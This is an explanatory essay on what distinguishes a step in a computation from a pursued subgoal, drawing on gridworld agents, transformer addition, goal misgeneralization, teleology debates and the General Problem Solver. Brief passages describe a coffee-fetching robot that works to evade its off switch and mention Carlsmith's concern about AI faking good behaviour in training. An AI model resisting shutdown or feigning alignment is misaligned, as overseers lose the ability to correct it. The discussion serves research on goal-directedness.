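# What distinguishes a step in a computation from a pursued subgoal

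## Steps, side effects and subgoals

A subgoal is an outcome that a system works to bring about because it serves some further goal. The literature on artificial intelligence (AI) also calls this an instrumental goal, in contrast to a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake. Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gives the example of wanting to drink milk. You have to drive to the store to get it, be inside your car to drive, and open the car door to get inside. Opening the door and being in the car are both subgoals.

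To drive somewhere, a person has to open the car door, and the engine's pistons have to move, though most drivers never think about the pistons. Here, a *step* is any intermediate state that contributes to a result, whether or not the system works to bring it about, so the open door and the moving pistons are both steps. What distinguishes the open door, which the driver pursues, from the moving pistons, which the driver doesn't?

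To add 47 and 38 by the method children learn at school, you first add seven and eight to get fifteen, write 5 under the units column and carry 1 to the tens. Then you add four, three and the carried 1 to get eight, so the answer is 85. Without the carried 1, the answer would be 75.

Suppose an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions from what it observes, is on a grid of squares. It has to reach a goal square behind a locked door, and the key is in a far corner. The agent walks to the corner, picks up the key, opens the door and reaches the goal. Getting the key is as necessary for reaching the goal as the carry was for the sum.

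A step and a pursued subgoal respond differently to interference. If someone erases the carried 1 before a machine following the school method gets to the tens column, the machine adds four and three, writes 7 and stops, and nothing it does tends to restore the 1. If someone moves the key to another corner while the agent is walking towards it, the agent changes course. Interference can also remove the need for the carry or the key. If someone tears off the tens column, so that nothing will ever use the carry, the machine still carries a 1, because the carry results from adding seven and eight. If someone opens the door in advance, the agent walks through and leaves the key where it is, because it was fetching the key to open the door.

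(It would be a mistake to conclude that things in the world are subgoals and things inside a calculation are steps. A robot that executes a fixed list of moves can also end up at the goal with the key. If the key has moved, that robot closes its gripper on air and then walks into the locked door, so for that robot the key was only a step. And a pupil who has lost marks for forgotten carries may write the 1 extra large, check that it is there, and restore it if it smudges. That pupil pursues the carry.)

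If we add a bell that rings whenever the key leaves its hook, it will ring on every successful run. The agent may well foresee the ringing, but the ringing does nothing to open the door. It is a *side effect*, a result of an action that plays no part in why the agent chose the action. If the bell's wire were cut, the agent would act as before. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, make the same distinction using the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would no longer want the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would want it just as much if the car were certain to burn anyway. So he intended to get the money and did not intend to destroy the car, which Ward and colleagues go on to derive from a formal causal definition.

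The law can put the boundary elsewhere. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes oblique intent, under which a person intends a side effect if it was extremely likely to follow. By that standard, the agent intends the ringing. This may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it does not help predict whether the agent will repair a broken bell. Under another rule in the paper, anyone who intends an end also intends the intermediate results that must come first. This rule cannot settle the whole question because it assumes an agent that is aware of the results and free to choose its actions. The adding machine is neither, so the rule does not apply to the carry.

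The distinction matters mostly for prediction. If an agent pursues the key and the key is shut in a cupboard, one should expect it to try the cupboard or look for a spare, even if nobody has seen it do either. When a mere step is blocked, the process just stalls or gives a wrong result. Ward and colleagues also describe a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If staying on is just a condition that happens to hold while the robot works, the off switch is enough to stop it. If the robot works to stay on because the coffee depends on it, blocking one way of evading the switch gives it a reason to find another.

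### Four candidate criteria

Four properties might distinguish a subgoal from a mere step. All four are still proposals, and a computation may show some of them but not others.

One criterion for pursuit is robustness to perturbation. A system meets it if the system still reaches an outcome when somebody changes the system or its surroundings to test whether it will.

Another is persistence across contexts, meaning that the system pursues the same outcome when the time, setting or task changes. If an agent goes to keys in only one maze and along only one path, that is weak evidence that it seeks keys.

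Counterfactual pursuit concerns what the system would do if the outcome were already secured or no longer useful. The evidence from real agents can be mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues found that an AI agent in a grid much like the one above picked up the key in every run that required it and in 17% of runs that did not.

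The last is internal representation. The system has an internal state that carries information about the outcome, it uses the state for that information, and the state can be wrong. For example, an agent with an outdated record of where the key is will navigate competently to the wrong corner.

### Networks and the tools for examining them

Much of the evidence on these criteria comes from neural networks, which are AI models built from simple connected units arranged in *layers*. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The strengths of the connections are the network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Because programmers don't write the network's method by hand, they can't simply look up whether it has subgoals.

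*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input. Unlike weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. A *language model* is a network trained on large amounts of text. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and writes one token at a time. *Reinforcement learning* is training that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Training an agent this way produces a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on observations. The reward shapes the policy, but the policy does not always pursue whatever earned the reward.

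Four tools matter for looking inside a network. One is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from the network's activations, such as whether an agent is about to turn left. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a probe may sometimes learn the task by itself instead of uncovering anything in the network. They therefore rate probing as weak evidence about causes.

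The other three tools change the network's activity. In *ablation*, researchers remove part of the activity, or set it to zero or its average, and see what stops working. In *activation patching*, they replace activations in one run with activations from another and see whether the output follows. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known experiment that used the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experimenters first scrambled the network's input for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" a much less likely answer. They then restored the original activations one location at a time to find which of them brought the answer back. *Steering* means adding to activations or scaling them to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Researchers commonly run the model on prompts that elicit some behaviour and on prompts that elicit its opposite, take the difference between the average activations,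 and add it during later runs.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) used these tools to study the carried digit itself in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They trained 46 small networks on addition, subtraction or both, using the transformer design behind most language models. The networks write their answers from left to right, but the first digit can depend on the rightmost pair, as it does in 555 + 448 = 1003. A pair of digits that sums to ten or more always sends a carry to the left, a pair that sums to eight or less never does, and a pair that sums to nine does so only if it receives a carry from its right. Analysis of the accurate networks suggested that they sort pairs into these three cases, then combine neighbouring pairs to resolve the uncertain ones.

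In the models that Quirke and colleagues studied most closely, they patched in activations that changed only the deciding carry. Only the affected digit of the answer changed, and control patches that preserved the carry's value had no such effect. They also found that no single component was necessary, because several supplied the carry redundantly.

The networks represent the carry, their answer causally depends on it, and it survives some damage, but nothing in the results suggests that the networks work to bring carries about. The two digits in each pair fix that pair's own carry, and when one component fails, the carry survives because spare components were already doing the same work. The agent is robust in a different way, because it changes what it does when the key moves. If robustness and representation are to count as signs of a subgoal, they must mean more than that the outcome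 still occurs and that something inside the system stands for it.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the expected step exists. Quirke and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model from Anthropic, adds by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the sum's rough size. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites a similar finding for other language models, which rely on heuristics tied to ranges of inputs and have no part dedicated to routing carries. A model that gets sums right may therefore never have learned to carry digits in the way taught at school.

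### Final goals and habits

An agent that reliably goes out of its way to get a key might not be pursuing the key as a subgoal. It might want keys for their own sake or pick them up out of habit.

A standard example of the first possibility comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opened chests earned reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting more keys always helped. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the picture of its own collected keys in the corner of the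 screen.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but they allow that other objectives might explain the behaviour. A later version of the task makes it easier to see why training did not settle which objective the agent learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal, under which keys have only instrumental value, with a substitute goal that also rewards keys for themselves. The two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but usually to different behaviour in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent trained only on the first kind of maze can therefore behave much the same whether it treats keys as a means or as an end.

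The same confusion can arise when a machine learns from people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may be eating them for her health, and an assistant that guesses wrong will be unhelpful in a way that depends on which mistake it makes. The paper also gives a simple example in which an agent rewarded for things people value as means to other ends does not act as people do, and brings about highly undesirable outcomes.

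The other possibility is that an apparent subgoal is a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes the usual distinction from psychology, in which a goal-directed action depends on its expected outcome, while a cue triggers a habitual action whatever the outcome is now worth. The classic test is outcome devaluation. The experimenter trains an action that earns a reward, makes the reward worthless, and sees whether the action stops or, like a habit, continues.

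This test has a gap in the key example, though. If the agent picks up the key even when the door is already open, the cause could be habit or a final goal of having keys. A further change, such as blocking the usual path to the key, could tell these apart, because an agent that wants keys should look for another way to get them, while one acting from a habit tied to the old path should not. Repetition alone is a poor guide. Everitt and colleagues' *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats rebuilding a collapsed tower of blocks as a natural sign of goal-directedness, but warns against reading too much into how many times a model repeats a measurement. Language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may not reflect diligence. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) applies a similar caution to behaviour that looks strategic. A model might behave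 this way because of misunderstood instructions, sensitivity to the wording of a request, or associations from training, without having judged the behaviour useful.

Some doubt that further tests would ever settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because any goal can be described more or less finely. For example, an agent's goal might be a particular key, any key that fits, or just an open door. They are right that goals can always be described more finely, but these three descriptions predict different behavior when there is a spare key on the floor and a lever beside the door. If the agent pulls the lever and ignores both keys, that is at least partial evidence that its goal is just an open door.

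## Philosophical accounts of what pursuing an end consists in

Some philosophers hold that pursuing an end is a pattern of behaviour that both torpedoes and people can show. Others hold that it requires something inside the agent, such as an intention. A few doubt that there is any fact about which systems pursue which ends. The behavioural view took its modern form in the 1940s, when engineers were building self-steering weapons.

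### Feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to classify behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves. They called behaviour purposeful if one could interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though its maker had a purpose for it, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

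The torpedo differs in using negative feedback. It compares its heading with the direction of the target and turns to reduce the error. The signals that steer it come from the target's current position, so no future event has to cause an earlier one. Talk of purpose had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require such backward causation.

Part of an action can proceed without feedback. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that no signal about the frog's movement could reach the snake's muscles in time to change the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues still class the strike as purposeful. Taken alone, though, the strike resembles the robot that executes a fixed list of moves, because it misses if the frog jumps in time. Over a longer period, the snake looks more like a pursuer, since it aims before it strikes and can aim again after a miss. Whether behaviour counts as pursuit can therefore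 depend on how much of it one examines.

Some feedback also involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever source it is reacting to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. This comes close to pursuing a subgoal. The cat heads for an empty patch of floor because the mouse will soon be there, and if the mouse turns, it heads for a different patch.

### Plasticity and persistence

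Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed general theories of goal-directedness in the 1950s and early 1960s. The theories differed in detail; for instance, Sommerhoff defined his terms by what a system would do in different circumstances, and Nagel added conditions on how the system is organised. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out their two core ideas. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it heads for its prey from anywhere in the field, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey moves.

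Despite its name, persistence in Nagel's sense is close to the criterion of robustness to perturbation, and not to persistence across contexts.

Neither definition mentions goals, intentions or designers, because Nagel and the others wanted to explain purpose without referring to purposes. Under these definitions, a weapon could be organised to pursue the wrong people, whatever its designer intended. The definitions also exclude some processes that run reliably to a fixed end. Nagel's example was the knee-jerk reflex, which lacks persistence, as Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. If someone holds the shin still, no other movement raises the foot instead.

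A thermostat set to 20°C turns the boiler on if someone opens a window and the room cools, and turns the boiler off when the room is warm again. It is therefore persistent, within limits that depend on the boiler's power. It is only slightly plastic, because it can start from many temperatures but has just one means of raising the temperature.

By Nagel's criteria, an ordinary thermostat is directed at the room's temperature but not at the boiler's running, even though the boiler must run to warm the room. If the boiler's fuse blows, the thermostat leaves its switch closed and the room gets colder. Nothing the thermostat does tends to restart the boiler. Some heating systems, however, have a second controller that keeps the water in the pipes at a target temperature set by the room controller. If the water cools, the second controller burns more gas. When the room is warm enough, the room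 controller lowers the target. Such a system corrects disturbances to the water's temperature, but only while the room needs hot water. A device that nobody would credit with thoughts can therefore meet most of the requirements for having a subgoal.

### The marble in the bowl

Plasticity and persistence are very common. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers a marble in a bowl. The marble is plastic because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and persistent because it rolls back if you flick it. Yet hardly anyone thinks that it is pursuing the bottom of the bowl. Nagel himself conceded that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous.

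His solution was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. The most useful version applies this requirement to the disturbance and the correction, which must be independent of each other except for the link the system itself provides.

The marble seems to fail this requirement. If it has mass *m* and sits at an angle θ from the bottom of a round bowl, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of *mg* sin θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so the marble's angle fixes the force. In the thermostat, by contrast, the room's temperature and the boiler's output can occur in any combination. If you cut the wire, for example, the boiler can stay off in a cold room. Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, a pair of weights on spinning arms that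 swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

Bedau argues that no version of the requirement works. If the system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length changes with the temperature. If it needs two independent correcting forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. If the correcting forces must also be coordinated, the requirement excludes a real case of pursuing an end. Mammals keep their blood at about 90% water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, but each responds only to the blood, not to the other. Against the version about the link, Bedau points out that a bowl can be broken just as a thermostat can. If you slice off the bowl's sides, the marble no longer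 comes back, so its return also depended on the structure of the system.

Nagel has a fair reply to this last objection. If you cut the thermostat's wire, the boiler can still heat the room, but no longer in response to the cold. If you slice the sides off the bowl, no correcting force remains. This suggests that the correction must be able to occur without the disturbance, and that the system must connect the two. An agent in a grid easily meets that condition. It can turn left whether or not anyone has moved the key, so if it turns left when the key moves left, that is because of how the agent works.

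Bedau himself proposes that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl lacks *value*, because it does no good to anyone or anything. If a creature had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movements would have a function because they would benefit the creature. Bedau offers benefit as a necessary condition, not a complete account. Benefit may well explain why a kidney seems to have a purpose and a pendulum doesn't. It helps less in telling subgoals from steps, since the carried 1 is as useful to the person who wants the sum as the key is to the agent that wants to get through the door.

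### Goals that are never reached

A system can, it seems, pursue an outcome that it never reaches. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but turns too far each time, so that it swings more and more widely and misses. The machine is still steering towards the light, which counts against the view that pursuing an outcome consists in reaching it by many routes and despite disturbances.

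Sometimes the goal doesn't exist. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Suppose we score the mouse by how closely its behaviour matches the best strategy for getting cheese. With no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so aimless wandering scores as well as a careful search.

The obvious fix, asking what the system would have done in other circumstances, is hard to turn into a definition. It works for the searching mouse, which would have gone to the cheese if there had been any. Tugby explains the difficulty using an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. We might say the cat was after a mouse because it would have caught one if one had appeared. But suppose its owner would have put down some salmon just as the mouse appeared, and the cat would have gone for the salmon.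 Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, although it was waiting for one. Scheffler noted that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if there had been one nearby, but it wasn't crouching there for cream.

Someone who adds the condition that nothing interferes must specify what counts as interference, and nobody can list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition amounts to the trivial claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

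These examples do more damage to the definition than to the test. Both the salmon and the cream change what the cat does next, when the question is why it crouched there in the first place. If the cat had known that there were no mice behind the wall, it would have gone elsewhere. If it had known that there was no cream in the house, it would have crouched there anyway. (Formal definitions of intention try to make this kind of question exact.)

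Tugby compares goals to properties such as being electrically live. A wire can be live even if a safety device would cut the power the moment anyone touched it. Many philosophers have concluded that being live is a real property of the wire, which explains what would happen if someone touched it and doesn't consist in what would happen. Tugby suggests taking the same view of goals. This means giving up Nagel's hope of explaining purpose in terms that don't themselves involve purpose, but an experimenter can accept that. On this view, what an agent does when somebody moves the key is evidence about its goal, and one misleading result does not settle what the goal is.

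### Attractors

An *attractor* is a set of states that a system moves towards from anywhere nearby and returns to after a small disturbance. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor for the marble. Francis Heylighen has recently used this idea to restate the older theory. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) cites his 2023 work for the view that a goal-directed system compensates for disturbances in the way a system returns to an attractor.

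*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the appeal of this view and its difficulty with subgoals. The experiment used Lenia, a computer simulation in which each cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it according to the cells around it. Some starting arrangements produce compact patterns, or "creatures", that travel across the grid and keep their shape. Cool and colleagues blanked out regions of the grid so that no cell could receive information from them. They then released four kinds of creature in ten such environments, facing in each of 360 directions. Three kinds tended to turn away from the blank regions, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth died on contact with them.

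To see why, the experimenters placed small blank patches at each point on a creature's body. A patch on the right flank made the creature turn left, and a patch on the left flank made it turn right. The creature made large turns only when it took a long time to recover and became badly distorted while recovering. Cool and colleagues treat each creature's normal shape as an attractor. They suggest that the creatures use their freedom to change heading in order to preserve their shape, which appears to be the more fundamental goal.

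That would make turning away a subgoal, but the evidence is weak. After a disturbance the creature recovers its shape, but nothing restores its old heading, because the rules of Lenia work the same way in every direction. The turn could simply result from recovering from a lopsided disturbance. If turning were a subgoal, one would expect a creature that could not turn in its usual way to turn in some other way, and the experiments did not test for that.

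A more general difficulty is that a system that reaches an attractor stays there, whereas an agent usually abandons a subgoal once it has served its purpose. An attractor theorist could reply that holding the key is an attractor only while the door is locked. If the agent loses the key during that time, it goes back for it, but once the door is open it no longer does. This reply seems right, but someone who watched only the agent and the key, without knowing about the door, would see an attractor that comes and goes for no apparent reason.

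Attractors are also very common. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They argue that if any state an observer can pick out as preferred counts as a goal, we lose the difference between standards a system generates for itself and functions its users assign to it. They therefore ask whether the system rebuilds the parts that keep it going, as a cell does. That may be a good criterion for life, but it would rule out the agent in the grid, which pursues the key without rebuilding anything.

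### Intended means

People usually pursue subgoals as parts of plans. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman described how agents treat a means they intend as part of a plan. They have to work out how to achieve it, they rule out other plans that conflict with it, and they keep track of whether they are succeeding and adjust their conduct.

Bratman illustrated this with two bombers who are trying to win the same war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it to terrify the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. This troubles him, but he has decided that destroying the factory is worth it. Both men are equally sure that children will die.

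Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the school is full and which bomb will kill them. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the factory, but not how to kill the children.

Next, suppose each of them considers moving some troops, which would help the war effort but also lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to reject the idea, since it would ruin his plan. Strategic Bomber can go ahead, and will presumably be relieved. Finally, suppose they learn in flight that the children have moved to another building. Terror Bomber changes course, and Strategic Bomber flies on to the factory.

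The change of course is persistence in Nagel's sense, and the search for a way to kill the children is related to plasticity. The troop movement adds a new point, that a subgoal can affect an agent's decisions about other matters even when nobody has disturbed the subgoal. An experimenter could look for this by offering an agent something useful that would also put the key out of reach.

Bratman distinguishes taking an outcome into account from intending it, in reply to the objection that Strategic Bomber chose the whole package, deaths included, and so must have intended all of it. Strategic Bomber considered the deaths when deciding, but afterwards he does nothing to ensure that they happen.

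Jonathan Bennett raised the harder problem that Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need the children to be dead. He only needs the enemy to believe they are dead until the war is over, so perhaps he intends only the belief, and the deaths are a side effect for him too. The best reply is that if killing the children is the only way he can see to produce the belief, he will plan how to kill them and follow them if they move. This behavior shows Bratman's three roles of intention at work. If he accepted a convincing hoax instead, we would learn that he wanted the deaths only for the sake of the belief, which would make them a subgoal, as they first seemed to be.

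Bratman showed that an agent can pursue an outcome without intending it. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Trying for both is still sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one. But the player can't rationally intend to hit both, because intentions have to be consistent with one another. Each target guides one hand and gives the player the problem of how to hit it, but neither rules out trying for the other. So a system may well pursue a subgoal that doesn't play all three roles. The three roles together are strong evidence of pursuit, but the absence of the second, ruling out conflicting options, is only weak evidence against it.

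### How a plan limits its subgoals

Bratman holds that intending a means restricts the agent's other plans. The rest of a plan also limits how an agent can sensibly pursue any one part of it. Some AI alignment researchers argue that limits of this kind distinguish subgoals from final goals.

Suppose the agent in the grid could get to the key faster by knocking down a bridge, but the bridge is the only way back to the door. If the agent wants the key in order to open the door, it has a reason to leave the bridge standing that it wouldn't have if it wanted only the key. The agent doesn't need a separate rule about bridges, because the limit follows from what the key is for. The limits are broader when the agent doesn't know what it will need later. A cook making one dish in a busy restaurant has reason not to use up the eggs or ruin the pans, even if doing so would get that dish out sooner,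 because other orders are coming.

This gives experimenters something else to look for, but it isn't conclusive. An agent with two final goals, to have keys and to keep bridges intact, would also spare the bridge. And an agent that wants the key only to open the door may still destroy the bridge because it hasn't realised it will need to cross back.

Others reply that subgoals and final goals differ in degree, depending on how closely something else controls the pursuit. For example, someone who wants caffeine might decide on coffee, find that the machine is broken and make tea instead. Their pursuit of coffee is closely controlled, since it ends as soon as tea will do. Under looser control, the same person might walk to a café in the rain for coffee even though they could make tea at home. Most cases may be near one end or the other, but some will fall in between. The agent studied by Arghal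 and colleagues, which sometimes picked up a key it didn't need, may be one of these, although habit would also explain its behavior.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, gives a reason to expect many cases where subgoals are hard to distinguish from other parts of a system. He contrasts clean goal-directedness, where a system has a goal in one place and a general ability to pursue goals in another, with messy goal-directedness, where behaviour that looks goal-directed comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. Final goals, subgoals, abilities and beliefs are much harder to separate in a messy system. He suspects humans are somewhere in the middle. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules would work badly in another market.

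If Carlsmith is right, it may be a mistake to ask for a complete list of an agent's subgoals. One can still ask how the agent acts toward a single outcome under a stated range of disturbances. For example, a trader may look for another seller when the usual one is closed, but keep buying the same bonds after the reason for holding them has gone.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Nagel thought it at least an open question whether there is always an objective basis for distinguishing systems that have goals from systems that don't. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, he pointed out that people once regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, and stopped doing so as physics improved.

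Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how a system's goals depend on interpretation. You could predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its design, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and he held that a system has beliefs and goals if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that, on this view, several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

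Dennett denied that this makes goals a matter of taste. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and argued that without the intentional stance they would miss real patterns in human behaviour. A simple thermostat fits many descriptions, since with different connections the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As a system becomes more richly connected to its surroundings, fewer descriptions fit it, and eventually there may be little choice among them.

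Dennett describes a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know when playing against the program, but nothing in the program represented that aim. The tendency emerged from everything else the program did. A natural way to test whether the program pursues an early queen as a subgoal would be to block the queen in many different positions and see whether the program takes extra steps to free it. If it does, requiring the aim to be written down somewhere inside seems too strict. If it doesn't, the programmer's remark only described a habit.

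Many philosophers hold, against Dennett, that a goal must cause the behaviour it explains. Donald Davidson gave the classic argument in 1963. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. Someone who drives to a street may have reasons to visit both a bakery and a friend there, but make the trip because of only one of them. Davidson took this "because" to be causal. A follower of Dennett can reply that the difference would show in what she did if the bakery were closed. A follower of Davidson can accept that, but ask what makes it true that she would turn back if she had come for the bakery. Presumably it is something in her.

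Davidson himself later showed that an inner cause is not enough. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and realises that he could save himself by letting go. This so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. The desire has to cause the behaviour in the right way, and no account of that way is generally accepted. Control is plausibly part of it. If the rope had caught on his glove, a climber who meant to drop the man would have shaken it free, but one whose hands had merely gone weak would not. So an account based on inner causes also needs something like persistence.

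Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that a system's behaviour cannot settle whether it has goals of its own. She describes simulated creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Their brains were networks of at most eight elements. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 evolution runs had produced creatures that did the task perfectly. In six of the 13, the network contained loops, while in some of the others signals passed only forwards, from sensors to motors. Using a theory that measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another, Albantakis argues that only a network with such mutual constraint is an entity in its own right, and that goals could be meaningful only for such an entity.

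Albantakis asks whether a goal means anything to the system that has it. Whether a creature will keep pursuing a block that changes course is a separate question, and creatures of both kinds caught every block they were supposed to catch. Still, equal scores on one task don't guarantee equal behaviour elsewhere. Albantakis reports that a harder version of the task, which needed more memory, led to more integrated networks.

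Rajcic and Søgaard distrust behavioural and internal evidence alike. Besides the problem of how finely to describe a goal, they point out that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms, so there may be no common inner sign to look for. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to search for something yellow may be heading for the cheese without having any inner state that is about cheese. (What it takes for an inner state to be about something is a separate problem.)

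To support the point about mechanisms, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. Given enough data to judge by, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no unique signature inside a network, though they acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault. The networks also only sorted points into groups and did not act on anything, so it is questionable to call their tasks goals. Raw weights are unlikely to reveal goals anyway, because they don't show what a network is doing at any given moment. The result is evidence against reading goals off weights by this method, but changing a network's activity and observing what it does might still be informative.

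Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can study features such as persistence and the effects of interventions without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. The dispute is therefore smaller than their title suggests. If an agent goes after a key wherever it is placed, and ignores the key once the door is open, a Dennettian will call this a pattern and a Davidsonian will look for its cause, but both will predict that the agent will go wherever the key is moved while the door is still closed.

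## Systems built with explicit subgoals

Subgoals that a programmer has written into a program and can point to are less open to dispute than any we attribute to a torpedo or a cat. Such programs are therefore useful for testing the four criteria. A criterion is too strict if it misses a subgoal we know is there, and too loose if it also counts the program's bookkeeping as a subgoal.

### The General Problem Solver

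In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they built to imitate college students solving logic problems while thinking aloud. Its main method is means-ends analysis, which they illustrated with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, which a car can change. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

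The General Problem Solver (GPS) starts with descriptions of the present situation and the desired one. It also has a list of operators, actions that turn one situation into another, and a table of which operators affect which differences. It compares the two descriptions, takes the most difficult difference and looks up an operator that reduces it. If the present situation doesn't meet the operator's requirements, GPS sets a new goal of reaching a situation that does, and applies the same procedure to that goal.

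Newell and colleagues worked with logic and trigonometry, but their methods also fit the agent that needs a key to get through a locked door. Suppose GPS ranks a locked door as the most difficult difference, then a missing key, then being in the wrong place. Leaving out goals that it would achieve immediately, GPS would proceed like this:

| Line | What GPS does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: be on the goal square | Final goal |
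| 2 | Compare the situation with the goal: wrong place | Step |
| 3 | Look up what changes place: walking | Step |
| 4 | Goal: walk to the goal square | Subgoal |
| 5 | Compare the situation with what the walk requires: door locked | Step |
| 6 | Goal: get the door open | Subgoal |
| 7 | Look up what opens doors: unlocking | Step |
| 8 | Goal: unlock the door | Subgoal |
| 9 | Compare the situation with what unlocking requires: no key in hand | Step |
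| 10 | Goal: have the key | Subgoal |
| 11 | Look up what puts keys in hand: picking up | Step |
| 12 | Goal: pick up the key | Subgoal |
| 13 | Compare the situation with what picking up requires: wrong place | Step |
| 14 | Goal: be in the key's corner | Subgoal |
| 15 | Walk to the corner and pick up the key | Step |
| 16 | Compare again: key in hand, but not at the door | Step |
| 17 | Goal: be at the door | Subgoal |
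| 18 | Walk to the door, unlock it and walk to the goal square | Step |

The published traces show the same division, since Newell and colleagues number the goals but not the comparisons and look-ups. The comparison in line 9 is as necessary as the key, because without it GPS would never look for a key. But for the key, unlike the comparison, GPS has a description of the result that it tries to make true and a second method to use if the first fails.

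The ranking explains why the agent walks away from the door. Newell and colleagues thought it worth removing a difficult difference even if that created easier ones, and distance from the door is an easy difference to remove.

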